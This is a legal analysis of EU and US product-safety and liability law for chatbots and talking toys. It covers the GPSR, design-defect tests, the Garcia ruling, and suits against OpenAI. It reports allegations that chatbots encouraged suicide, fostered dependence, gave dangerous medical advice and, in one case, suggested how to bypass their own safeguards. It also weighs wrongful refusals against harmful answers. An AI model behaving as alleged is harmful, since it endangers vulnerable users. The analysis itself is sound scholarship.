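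Even if software can be a product, a chatbot company could argue that it supplies a service, which the GPSR doesn't cover. The Commission's guidelines don't explain why a hosted chatbot is a product, but one of their examples suggests an answer. The GPSR covers a gym's exercise machines, even though the gym provides a service, because customers operate the machines themselves. Chatbot users also operate the software themselves. The comparison is limited, however, because a treadmill is clearly an item, which is less certain for a hosted chatbot.

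The guidelines don't bind courts. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the legislation has legal force, that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and that the Commission might take a different position before the Court. A court could reasonably decide either way, because the legislative history supports Lölfing's reading and the broad wording supports the Commission's. Companies can't wait for a ruling, though. *New Commission guidelines on the GPSR* (2025), by the German law firm Noerr, expects enforcement authorities to use the guidelines as an aid to interpretation, so an authority may treat a chatbot as a product long before a court decides whether it is one.

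### What the maker of a free chatbot would have to do

Suppose a company offers a free companion chatbot as a phone app. If the Commission is right and no more specific EU law covers the risks in question, the company's first duty would be to analyze those risks before release.

A chatbot company would have to consider all likely users of its app, including children, even if it markets the app to adults. Where no official European standard covers a risk such as emotional dependence, the company would have to draw on other evidence, including scientific opinion, industry codes and what consumers can reasonably expect. Article 2 also requires due account of the precautionary principle, which the Commission takes to mean that companies should act when they have reasonable grounds for concern, even if the science is unsettled.

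The company must record the analysis in a technical file. The Commission wants the company to list every risk it has identified, however small, and to keep the file up to date. It also expects separate files for versions of a product that differ in ways that may affect safety. A toaster maker might write one file every few years, but a company that retrains its chatbot every month could need a new one each time.

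Other paperwork requirements fit software badly. The product must carry an identifying number, the manufacturer's name, and a postal and an electronic address. A company outside the EU must also name a responsible person inside it. The Commission says that digital labels alone are not enough, and its FAQ makes no exception for software, which has no surface to put a label on. Project DISCO had objected during the debate, asking whether developers would have to give their software a batch number. A version number and a contact page inside the app would serve the same purpose, so the poor fit is a better reason to adjust the rules than to exempt chatbots.

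After release, the company must give users a public way to complain. It must investigate complaints that its product is dangerous and keep a register of them. It may keep only the personal data needed for the investigation, and for no more than five years. That limit could be awkward to apply when the evidence is a long and intimate conversation, because an investigator may have to read all of it to understand one reply.

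The duty to report deaths and serious harm to health covers both illnesses and injuries, even if they are temporary. The company must notify the authorities in the country where the harm happened, without undue delay once it knows of the accident.

In its FAQ, the Commission sets a low threshold for causation. If the circumstances suggest that the product's safety may have played a part, the company should report first and test the product afterward. It normally wouldn't have to report that someone had tripped over a toy on the floor. It probably would have to report a suicide that followed months of conversations about suicide with a chatbot, even though lawyers might dispute the cause. The harm must also be serious, so the company wouldn't have to report that a user slept badly for one night.

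Finally, the company must correct a dangerous chatbot and report it through an EU web portal called the Safety Business Gateway. The Commission's examples of corrective measures include recalls, withdrawals, warnings, a halt to sales and destruction of the product. They don't include a software update, but the duty to bring a product "into conformity" is broad enough to cover one.

The company should monitor whether the measure works and adapt it if necessary. Authorities can demand progress reports and decide when the correction is complete. If a company announced that it had retrained its model, they could therefore keep the case open at least until they were satisfied that the harmful replies had stopped.

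### When an update creates a new manufacturer

Companies often change software after supplying it, and sometimes the company making the change isn't the original manufacturer. Article 13 of the GPSR decides when that other company takes on a manufacturer's duties. It must have made a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change that affects the product's safety and meets all three of these conditions:

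- The original risk assessment did not foresee the change.
- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.
- Consumers did not make the change for their own use, or have someone make it for them.

Suppose a small firm sells a companion app that runs on a rented model, and the supplier replaces the model with one that, unlike the old one, encourages self-harm. If the app maker had not foreseen such a change in its risk assessment, the supplier could become a manufacturer under the GPSR. Its duties would cover only the part it had changed, unless the change affected the safety of the whole product. Under the preamble, the supplier would have to show that the rest of the product was unaffected, which would be difficult for an app whose main function is conversation.

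Article 13 changes nothing when a manufacturer updates its own chatbot, because the manufacturer is already responsible. But the preamble calls for a new risk assessment when a software update substantially modifies a product and affects its safety.

This gives companies a reason to predict change in vague terms. A company that mentions "periodic retraining" in its first assessment could argue that it foresaw every later version. The FDA also lets medical device makers plan in advance for changes they foresee, but it reviews those plans, whereas nobody has to approve a GPSR risk assessment. An authority could still answer that foreseeing a new model is different from foreseeing that the model would encourage self-harm.

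Users who give a chatbot a cruel personality for their own amusement don't become its manufacturers, but a company that retrains a downloadable model and offers the result to consumers may well become a manufacturer. For cases in between, Lölfing finds it unclear exactly when a change to an AI product is substantial, and advises manufacturers to agree in advance with anyone who may modify their products on who is responsible for what.

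### Recalling something nobody can return

The GPSR defines recalls and withdrawals by their aims, and uses "corrective measure" as the broader term without defining it. Legislators did not have hosted chatbots in mind when they wrote these terms, but each has a rough equivalent for a chatbot.

| Measure | Meaning in the GPSR | Rough equivalent for a free hosted chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | A measure aimed at the return of a product that consumers already have | Ending users' access, since they have nothing to send back |
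| Withdrawal | A measure that keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market | Removing the app from stores and refusing new users |
| Corrective measure | No definition, but it includes recalls and withdrawals | Retraining the model, filtering its replies or warning users |

Cooley understands that the Commission thinks app stores may count as online marketplaces, depending on their role in supplying apps. If so, an authority could order a store to remove a dangerous chatbot's listing, and the store would have two working days to act. This withdrawal wouldn't stop people who already had the app from using it.

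What consumers receive depends on whether a measure counts as a recall. After a recall, the company must offer them a choice of at least two of these remedies: repair, replacement or a refund of at least the price they paid. It may offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. If a repair or replacement takes too long or causes significant inconvenience, the consumer can insist on a refund. Consumers have no deadline for claiming a remedy and don't have to prove that the product is dangerous.

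These rights are worth little to the user of a free chatbot. The refund would be zero, and the user could hardly tell a repair from a replacement, since a repair would be an update and a replacement would be another version of the model. A paying subscriber has more to gain, but the GPSR doesn't specify whether a refund should cover the latest monthly fee or every fee since the subscription began. The company could also correct the model on its own servers and say that it had never started a recall, in which case it would not have to offer a choice of remedies.

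The rules on informing consumers have a similar weakness. A written recall notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall", tell people to stop using the product immediately, and avoid reassuring words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". For both recalls and safety warnings, the company must directly contact every affected consumer it can identify, which is easy for a chatbot company whose users have accounts. But a safety warning covers information people need to use a product safely. A company that fixed its chatbot overnight might argue that nobody needed a warning anymore, even though some users may still be following advice about a drug that the chatbot gave them before the fix.

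Companies also have a reason not to describe a product's withdrawal as a safety measure. According to a Cooley post on recalls, EU rules let national authorities presume that a product poses a serious risk if a company has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn it because it was dangerous. The presumption doesn't apply to purely commercial decisions. A company that retires a model because of safety problems may therefore prefer to attribute the decision to the model's age.

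### When toy law takes over

If the Commission is right, nearly all of the GPSR would apply to a companion chatbot on a phone. The talking bear is also a toy, so toy law displaces much of the GPSR for it. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can also displace parts of the GPSR. Cooley, in a post on the GPSR's broader idea of safety, notes that the AI Act's preamble describes the GPSR as a safety net for consumer AI that isn't high-risk.

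The GPSR's rules on manufacturers' duties, substantial modification and market surveillance don't apply to toys. Toy law and the EU's general rules on market surveillance take their place. The GPSR's rules on accident reports, online sales, Safety Gate and recall remedies still apply. The Council of the European Union relied on this arrangement in its text of the new toy law, which refers companies to the GPSR's procedures for reporting accidents.

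The Commission's FAQ cites newer technological aspects of toys with low-voltage components as an example of what toy law leaves to the GPSR's basic safety requirement. A toy bear's learning functions could be one such aspect.

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but its rules won't apply until 1 August 2030. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* applies the regulation to a conversational teddy bear. The regulation covers products for play by children under 14, so the bear is clearly a toy. *Talking Toys* argues that a children's chatbot that isn't built into a physical product is not a toy, because the regulation excludes interactive leisure software such as computer games and requires markings on a physical object. From June 2027 the Commission will be able to decide whether borderline products are toys.

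The new regulation does little about what the bear says. According to MediaLaws, it has no safety requirement written specifically for AI because it leaves most questions about AI, privacy and security to other laws. The preamble calls for an assessment of mental health risks from connected toys but gives no method, and MediaLaws finds no matching duty in the regulation's articles.

If that is correct, the GPSR should fill the gap, and a bear that fosters dependence could be dangerous under its general safety requirement. A toy company might reply that toy law already protects children's health as a whole, so there is no gap. Even if the company lost that argument, the GPSR's duties to analyze risks and investigate complaints would still not apply to it directly. Noerr infers from the guidelines that the Commission doesn't want manufacturers to have both sets of duties. An authority worried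 about dependence would therefore have to use the GPSR's safety standard with toy law's procedures, whereas for a chatbot on a phone it could rely on the GPSR for both.

### What Safety Gate shows about software

In early 2019, EU authorities used their alert system against a product with a security flaw, the Safe-KID-One children's smartwatch from the German company ENOX. Verdict reported that the flaw could let a malicious user find out where a child was. LIFARS's *Children’s Smartwatch Recalled Due to Privacy Concerns* (2019) reported that a stranger could also communicate with the child. The alert rated the risk as "serious", according to IOActive's *Kids’ Smart Watch Recalled Over Security Concerns* (2019).

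The alert came from Iceland, which takes part in the system but is not an EU member. It was based on the Radio Equipment Directive, which requires wireless devices to protect personal data. The case is therefore a precedent for acting against insecure software in a physical product, but not for using the general safety duty against software alone. It also did not involve the output of an AI model.

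Commentary on the GPSR by Cooley, Noerr and Taylor Wessing cites no Safety Gate alert over what an AI system told a user. Such an alert may still exist, because authorities publish new alerts every week and keep some of the system's data confidential. National authorities must send an alert within four working days after they or a company take measures against a product that poses a serious risk under the GPSR. Alerts are optional for lesser risks, so the public might never learn about a small correction to a chatbot.

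The alerts also depend on which products inspectors check. Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026) states that toys remain among the most frequently reported products and that about 97% of toy alerts concern rogue traders. The group represents established toy companies, so it has an interest in blaming others, but it reasonably points out that authorities inspect toys more often than most products. Inspectors may never test what a toy says, so a lack of alerts about toys' conversations would be weak evidence that talking toys are safe.

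A first decision against a chatbot under the GPSR could affect other EU countries. Once an authority in one member state finds a product dangerous, authorities in the others must presume that it is. The Commission can also restrict or ban a product throughout the EU if it poses a serious risk that can be handled effectively only at EU level and other EU law provides no adequate procedure. A company would probably challenge such a measure, and the Court of Justice could then finally be asked whether the GPSR covers stand-alone software.

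### New powers in the United Kingdom

The GPSR applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, where the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, passed in July 2025, gives ministers powers to update product safety rules. In a written answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Toys and Games* (2025), a minister said that the new powers would help the rules respond to technologies such as AI. The national product safety office was also studying what AI meant for the safety of consumer products, including toys.

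The British government later committed to reviewing its 2011 toy rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but said it would consult before deciding whether to change them. This approach could produce a rule written specifically for talking toys, which would avoid an argument over whether an older definition covers them. It also leaves more to ministers, who were still deciding in December 2025 whether the rules needed to change. In the EU, an authority can already try to apply the general safety duty to a chatbot.

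## What makes a trained model defective under US law?

Someone who sues over a product's design in the United States has to prove that the design was defective, and states disagree about how to judge that. Courts in some states ask what an ordinary consumer would expect from the product, others ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, and some accept either test. Courts developed both tests in cases about products like cars and power tools, whose behavior engineers can usually predict. A trained model is harder to predict because it can answer the same question well one day and dangerously the next.

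### What an ordinary consumer expects

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design. Jurors can conclude from their own experience that a parked car shouldn't catch fire.

The consumer-expectations test suits the worst chatbot cases. Few parents expect a homework helper to draw their child away from the family, and no one buys a plush bear expecting it to tell a four-year-old where to find knives. Jurors can see this without an engineer's testimony.

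The consumer-expectations test is less useful for ordinary errors. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, partly because companies tell them so on the screen. A company could argue that an informed consumer expects an occasional bad answer about medicine. The plaintiff could reply that people expect minor errors, such as a wrong date, but don't expect a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose.

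California also restricts the consumer-expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a wheel broke loose in a collision and crushed the driver's ankles. The state's supreme court held that jurors may apply the test only where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be, and few drivers know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. Jurors could probably use the test to judge a reply that encourages suicide. They would find it much harder to say how often a model can be allowed to misread an ambiguous question about sedatives, because no user sees more than a tiny share of its replies.

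### Whether a safer design was available

Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. In the Restatement (Third) of Torts version, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff usually needs an expert to show that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product and that it wouldn't have made the product much more expensive or less useful.

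States differ on who has to prove what in design-defect cases. Texas requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed. Florida's supreme court declined to require this in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test. California lets plaintiffs use either that test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The same chatbot could therefore be defective in Florida but not in Texas.

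Comparing alternative designs is difficult for trained models. An engineer can add a guard to a saw without changing the rest of the saw, but retraining a model to be more careful about drugs may also change how it responds to questions about cooking or grief. The alternative design is then a different model, and someone has to test all of it. A separate filter, an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations is more like the guard, which helps explain why plaintiffs so often complain that these features were missing.

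AI companies also release new versions often, and a plaintiff will want to use a safer later version as evidence. Federal courts don't allow evidence of a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, though a plaintiff may use it to show that the fix was feasible if the company disputes this. California courts allow it as proof of a defect in strict liability cases. Without a limit like the federal one, a company might hesitate to improve its model during a lawsuit.

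A plaintiff could try to avoid both tests by alleging a manufacturing defect. Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, so a reply that breaks those rules arguably departs from the maker's plan. But every user gets the same model, so a court might well decide that the rules describe what the company hoped to build and that the model it released is the design.

### Forty fewer dangerous answers, 50,000 more refusals

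Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 200,000, or 50 a day. An injured user's expert proposes an alternative design that would cut dangerous answers to 10 a day but would also wrongly refuse to help in 0.5% of conversations, or 50,000 a day.

The alternative prevents 40 dangerous answers a day and causes 1,250 wrongful refusals for each one prevented. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often a dangerous answer leads to harm and how much a refusal harms the person who gets it, neither of which the example specifies. The table below uses several values for each, counting only deaths.

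| Dangerous answers that lead to a death | Deaths prevented per year | Refusals per death prevented | Cost per death prevented, at 10 cents a refusal | Cost per death prevented, at $2 a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.6 | 1.25 million | $125,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 12.5 million | $1.25 million | $25 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 125 million | $12.5 million | $250 million |

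US agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million when they write safety rules. By that measure, the alternative is clearly better in the first row and clearly worse in the last row if refusals cost $2. In between, the result depends on whether a refused user loses a few seconds rephrasing the question or gives up on something important. Jurors don't have to calculate this way, and they may resent a company that did, as happened to Ford in the 1970s litigation over the Pinto's fuel tank.

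Refusals can also lead to deaths, because a refused user may miss a safety warning. If a wrongful refusal is even 1/1,250 as likely to cause a death as a dangerous answer, the alternative design saves no lives on balance. A company would make this argument, and would need evidence about what people do after a refusal to support it.

The plaintiff can respond with a better alternative. Suppose a filter checked only the 2% of conversations that touch on drugs, weapons or self-harm, and wrongly refused 0.5% of those, or 1,000 a day. If it prevented 30 of the 50 dangerous answers, the ratio would fall to about 33 wrongful refusals for each dangerous answer prevented. The plaintiff needs only one reasonable alternative, so the company gains little by rebutting the crudest design.

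Both sides would have to measure very rare events. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one dangerous answer on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of 3 million should contain about 15 under the current design and 3 under the alternative, which is enough to tell the two designs apart. An automated grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand would flag about 10,000 a day, and human reviewers would have to sort through those to find the 50 dangerous ones. The reviewers would also need an agreed definition of "dangerous".

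The company holds nearly all of this evidence. The plaintiff would ask the court for a large sample of conversations, internal test results, and records of any safer design the company considered and rejected. Other users' privacy is an obstacle, but it does not always prevent disclosure. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

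### From a speed filter to addictive feeds

Lawyers learned to sue over design features before chatbots were common, largely because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit showed them a way around that protection. Three young people had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100.

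Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the company, because the families objected to a filter Snap had built, not to anything a user had posted. It did not decide whether the filter was defective. Its reasoning about Section 230 fits chatbots well, because their replies come from the company's own model, but the company could still raise a free-speech defense.

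Families then used the same approach against social media companies over features such as endless feeds and weak age checks. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, examined the alleged defects one at a time and allowed product claims over several of them to proceed. She compared those features to tangible property. A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, overseeing the parallel cases in California state court, had rejected the product claims but allowed negligence claims.

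### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most detailed American ruling on chatbot defects. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, he became addicted within months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He grew withdrawn, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024, five days after his parents took away his phone, he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide moments later.

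His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that Character.AI was not a product and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

On the first argument, she noted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, as in the earlier cases over games and books. But she followed the Florida ruling on Lyft's app and treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects she listed included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

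The line is clear for an age check, which involves no conversation, but much less clear for mannerisms. The characters wrote "Uhm" and stammered to seem nervous, and many insisted that they were real people. Although these mannerisms are words, Conway counted them as design because the company had chosen them for its characters in general. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning may be too broad, since every conversation on an app is possible only because of how somebody designed the app.

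On free speech, Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But the company also had to show that the model's output was speech, and she thought it had offered only loose analogies to video games and social media. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to a language model. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind later.

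Free-speech advocates found the ruling unpersuasive. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the constitutional analysis "cursory". The company argued, in a passage quoted by AEI, that courts had often dismissed claims over allegedly harmful media before trial, including claims over suicides. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. Product lawyers gave the ruling more weight. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as applying the social media courts' reasoning to a chatbot.

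The ruling also matters for companies that supply models to others. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and provided the specialized computing it needed. Conway held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as the maker of a defective component. If other courts agree, a family could sue both the company that sold a talking bear and the firm whose model that company rented. Conway also let the claim over missing warnings proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

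Garcia and families in several other states agreed to settle with the defendants in January 2026, and the parties did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas. Other judges are free to reject that distinction.

### The social media trials of 2026

The first Los Angeles trial ended on 25 March 2026 with a verdict against Meta and Google's YouTube. The plaintiff, identified in court only as Kaley, had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Jurors blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta has to pay 70%. Good Morning America (2026) reported that jurors sided with Kaley ten to two on every question about negligence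 and failure to warn.

The verdict is encouraging for people suing chatbot companies, because jurors accepted that an app's design had caused psychological harm. But it was a negligence verdict, and after Kuhl's 2023 ruling the jurors didn't have to decide whether Instagram is a product or whether its design was defective under strict liability. Kuhl's court refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

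Other cases ended differently. In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, a fraction of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check ages more carefully and limit "like" counts.

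The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with a plaintiff during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November. These settlements avoided further rulings on what counts as a defect.

Meta's new limits also show that design is much easier to separate from content on social media than in a chatbot. Meta can turn off notifications without changing any posts. But a chatbot's strong tendency to agree is part of nearly everything it writes, so a court that ordered OpenAI to reduce it would be changing the replies.

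### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. They brought claims for strict liability and negligence over GPT-4o, the model he had used. They blame his death on features that they say encouraged him to rely on ChatGPT, including its memory of earlier conversations, its humanlike displays of empathy and its tendency to agree. They also allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and that its monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

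The last allegation is probably the strongest under the risk-utility test. OpenAI had already built the detector, so the parents can argue that the company should have acted on the warnings, without having to invent an alternative and guess at its cost. OpenAI could still present evidence of how often the detector was wrong and how users in distress respond when a chatbot cuts them off.

OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had been at risk before he used the product, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. His parents say that ChatGPT suggested a way to bypass the safeguards. US courts generally expect manufacturers to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could foresee that some teenagers would ignore its terms. It is less clear how far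 a company must go to stop someone determined to defeat a safeguard.

Later suits make similar claims about adults. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide. His family's suit alleges that GPT-4o encouraged him to isolate himself, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In March 2026, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft over severe psychiatric harm (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

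State governments have also sued AI companies. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. PPC Land lists ten counts in that suit, including strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, so Florida's courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company.

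On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

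These eight suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), so the states can avoid much of the argument over defects. A state that accuses OpenAI of deception has to compare what the company told the public about safety with what it knew, but doesn't have to propose a better model. A win would penalize OpenAI for its marketing without establishing that the model was defective, although a judge who ordered new safeguards would still have to decide which ones were reasonable.

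OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It also said any policy should apply to the whole industry. The new protections may help OpenAI argue that it is now careful, but plaintiffs in a California strict liability case could cite them as proof that a safer design was possible.

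These suits have so far produced mostly allegations and denials. Until a court rules on the evidence, Conway's order is still the main guide to what might make a chatbot defective.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. People could sue a developer over a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

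The bill would help less with the harder question of whether a model is defective. A plaintiff would still have to prove the defect, and a judge would still have to compare dangerous answers with wrongful refusals. Congress also cannot remove the free-speech defense by calling speech a product.

Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring from the Senate.

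### When the user's own words shape the reply

A plaintiff who proves a defect must also prove that it caused the injury. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff must show that the defect produced the reply and that the reply contributed to what the user did. Companies can dispute both, because the user's own messages helped produce the reply and the user decided how to act.

Researchers disagree about how much blame a user bears when an AI system acts independently. Mukherjee and Chang describe someone who asks an AI agent for a market report and gets one built on copyrighted material that the agent copied without being told to. They argue that the agent's autonomy makes it hard to blame the user. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case instead treats the user's conduct as the cause of the harm. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's observable behavior, including its safeguards, as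 evidence of the choices people made when they built it.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker can be liable for injuries that a bad design makes worse, even if the design didn't cause the crash. Carmakers know that drivers make mistakes. Similar reasoning could apply to chatbots. A company may not be responsible for a user's depression, but if it trained a model to agree with whatever users say, a depressed user's words would trigger that defect. A family suing the company would then have to show how much worse the chatbot made the user's condition, which is far harder to establish for a state of mind than for a broken ankle.

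Causation is harder to prove in cases of suicide, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. There are exceptions, such as when a hospital had custody of the patient. In Garcia, Conway agreed that the company had no such custody over Sewell. She still found that it owed him a duty of care, because it had allegedly released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was able to control that risk. Her ruling let Garcia's claim go forward, but Garcia still had to prove causation.

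Statistics can help show the first link, from the defect to the answer. In the worked example, the alternative design prevents 40 of 50 dangerous answers. If nothing sets the plaintiff's conversation apart from the other 49, the alternative had an 80% chance of preventing that answer, which meets the usual standard of "more likely than not". The narrower filter prevents 30 of 50, or 60%, which still passes. An alternative that prevented only 20, or 40%, would fail, even though it might save many people. Courts are wary of deciding what happened to one person from statistics alone.

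Replaying the conversation would give better evidence. As Gabison and Xian note, a model's behavior can vary even when the prompt is the same, so a single replay would show little. An expert could run the user's messages through the original model 1,000 times and through the alternative 1,000 times. If the original gave a dangerous reply 300 times and the alternative 20 times, jurors would have good reason to blame the design. The method works best for a single question, because in a conversation that lasted months, a different reply in the first week would have changed the user's later messages, and an expert can't know what those would have been.

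The expert would also need the original model, with the same instructions, filters and stored memories it had at the time. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, so a plaintiff's lawyer would be wise to ask the court early to order the company to preserve a working copy.

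## How the new EU Product Liability Directive treats software and AI

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (PLD) treats software as a product, whereas an American who sues over a chatbot has to persuade a court that it is one. Unlike some US states, the directive doesn't require claimants to propose a safer design. A family suing over a talking toy bear would still have to show that the toy was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company could also argue that the bear's replies are information, which the directive doesn't cover.

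### What the 1985 directive left unclear

According to *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, by the lawyers Michot and Kristensen (2026), the EU's 1985 directive limited products to movable goods and electricity. That definition clearly covered a washing machine whose faulty firmware flooded a kitchen. It was less clear whether a program that someone downloaded or used on a company's servers counted as a product, because nothing tangible changed hands. In the new directive's preamble, legislators acknowledge that AI and other new technologies had created legal uncertainty about the meaning of "product".

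Under the old law, a manufacturer could also generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation. This made sense for a ladder that rusted in someone's garden, but less sense for a program that worked safely for two years until its maker sent out a bad update.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old directive. Its original text covered products that went on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive still applied to products that went on the market before that date. Read literally, neither law covered products that went on the market on 9 December itself. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026" to close the gap.

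Older products stay under the old law, which matters for chatbots because ChatGPT has been available since 2022. But a substantial modification, which can include a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, can bring an older product under the new directive. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot in 2027 may face the new rules, though it could argue that the change wasn't substantial.

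### Software, online services and free code

The PLD's definition of a product expressly includes software. According to the preamble, software counts whether customers install it, reach it over a network or subscribe to it as an online service. Price doesn't matter, as long as the company supplies the software in the course of business. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in American courts that ChatGPT is a service would therefore achieve little in the EU.

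The PLD doesn't cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without that service. The preamble's examples include live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other products. The talking bear's remote model fits this description because the bear can't talk without it.

The toy company is liable for a defective component if it agreed to build the component into the toy or connect the two. The family could also sue the firm that supplied the model, and either company could have to pay the full amount. The supplier has a defense if the problem lies in the toy's design or in the toy company's instructions. A supplier whose model is reasonably safe for adults would argue that the defect came from putting the model in a toy for four-year-olds.

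The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code in a public repository isn't liable if the code later hurts someone. But if a company builds that code into a toy bear it sells, the company is liable for the injury.

The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software doesn't cover a product merely because it is free. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian app developer's guide to the new rules, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that the exemption would cover even a free tool on a business's own website. The directive doesn't address AI companies that let anyone download their models. A release that promotes a company's paid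 services looks commercial, but a court will have to decide.

### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under the PLD, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person believed, which resembles the American consumer-expectations test. The directive doesn't mention alternative designs, but courts must take all the circumstances into account and may well ask whether the company could have avoided the danger.

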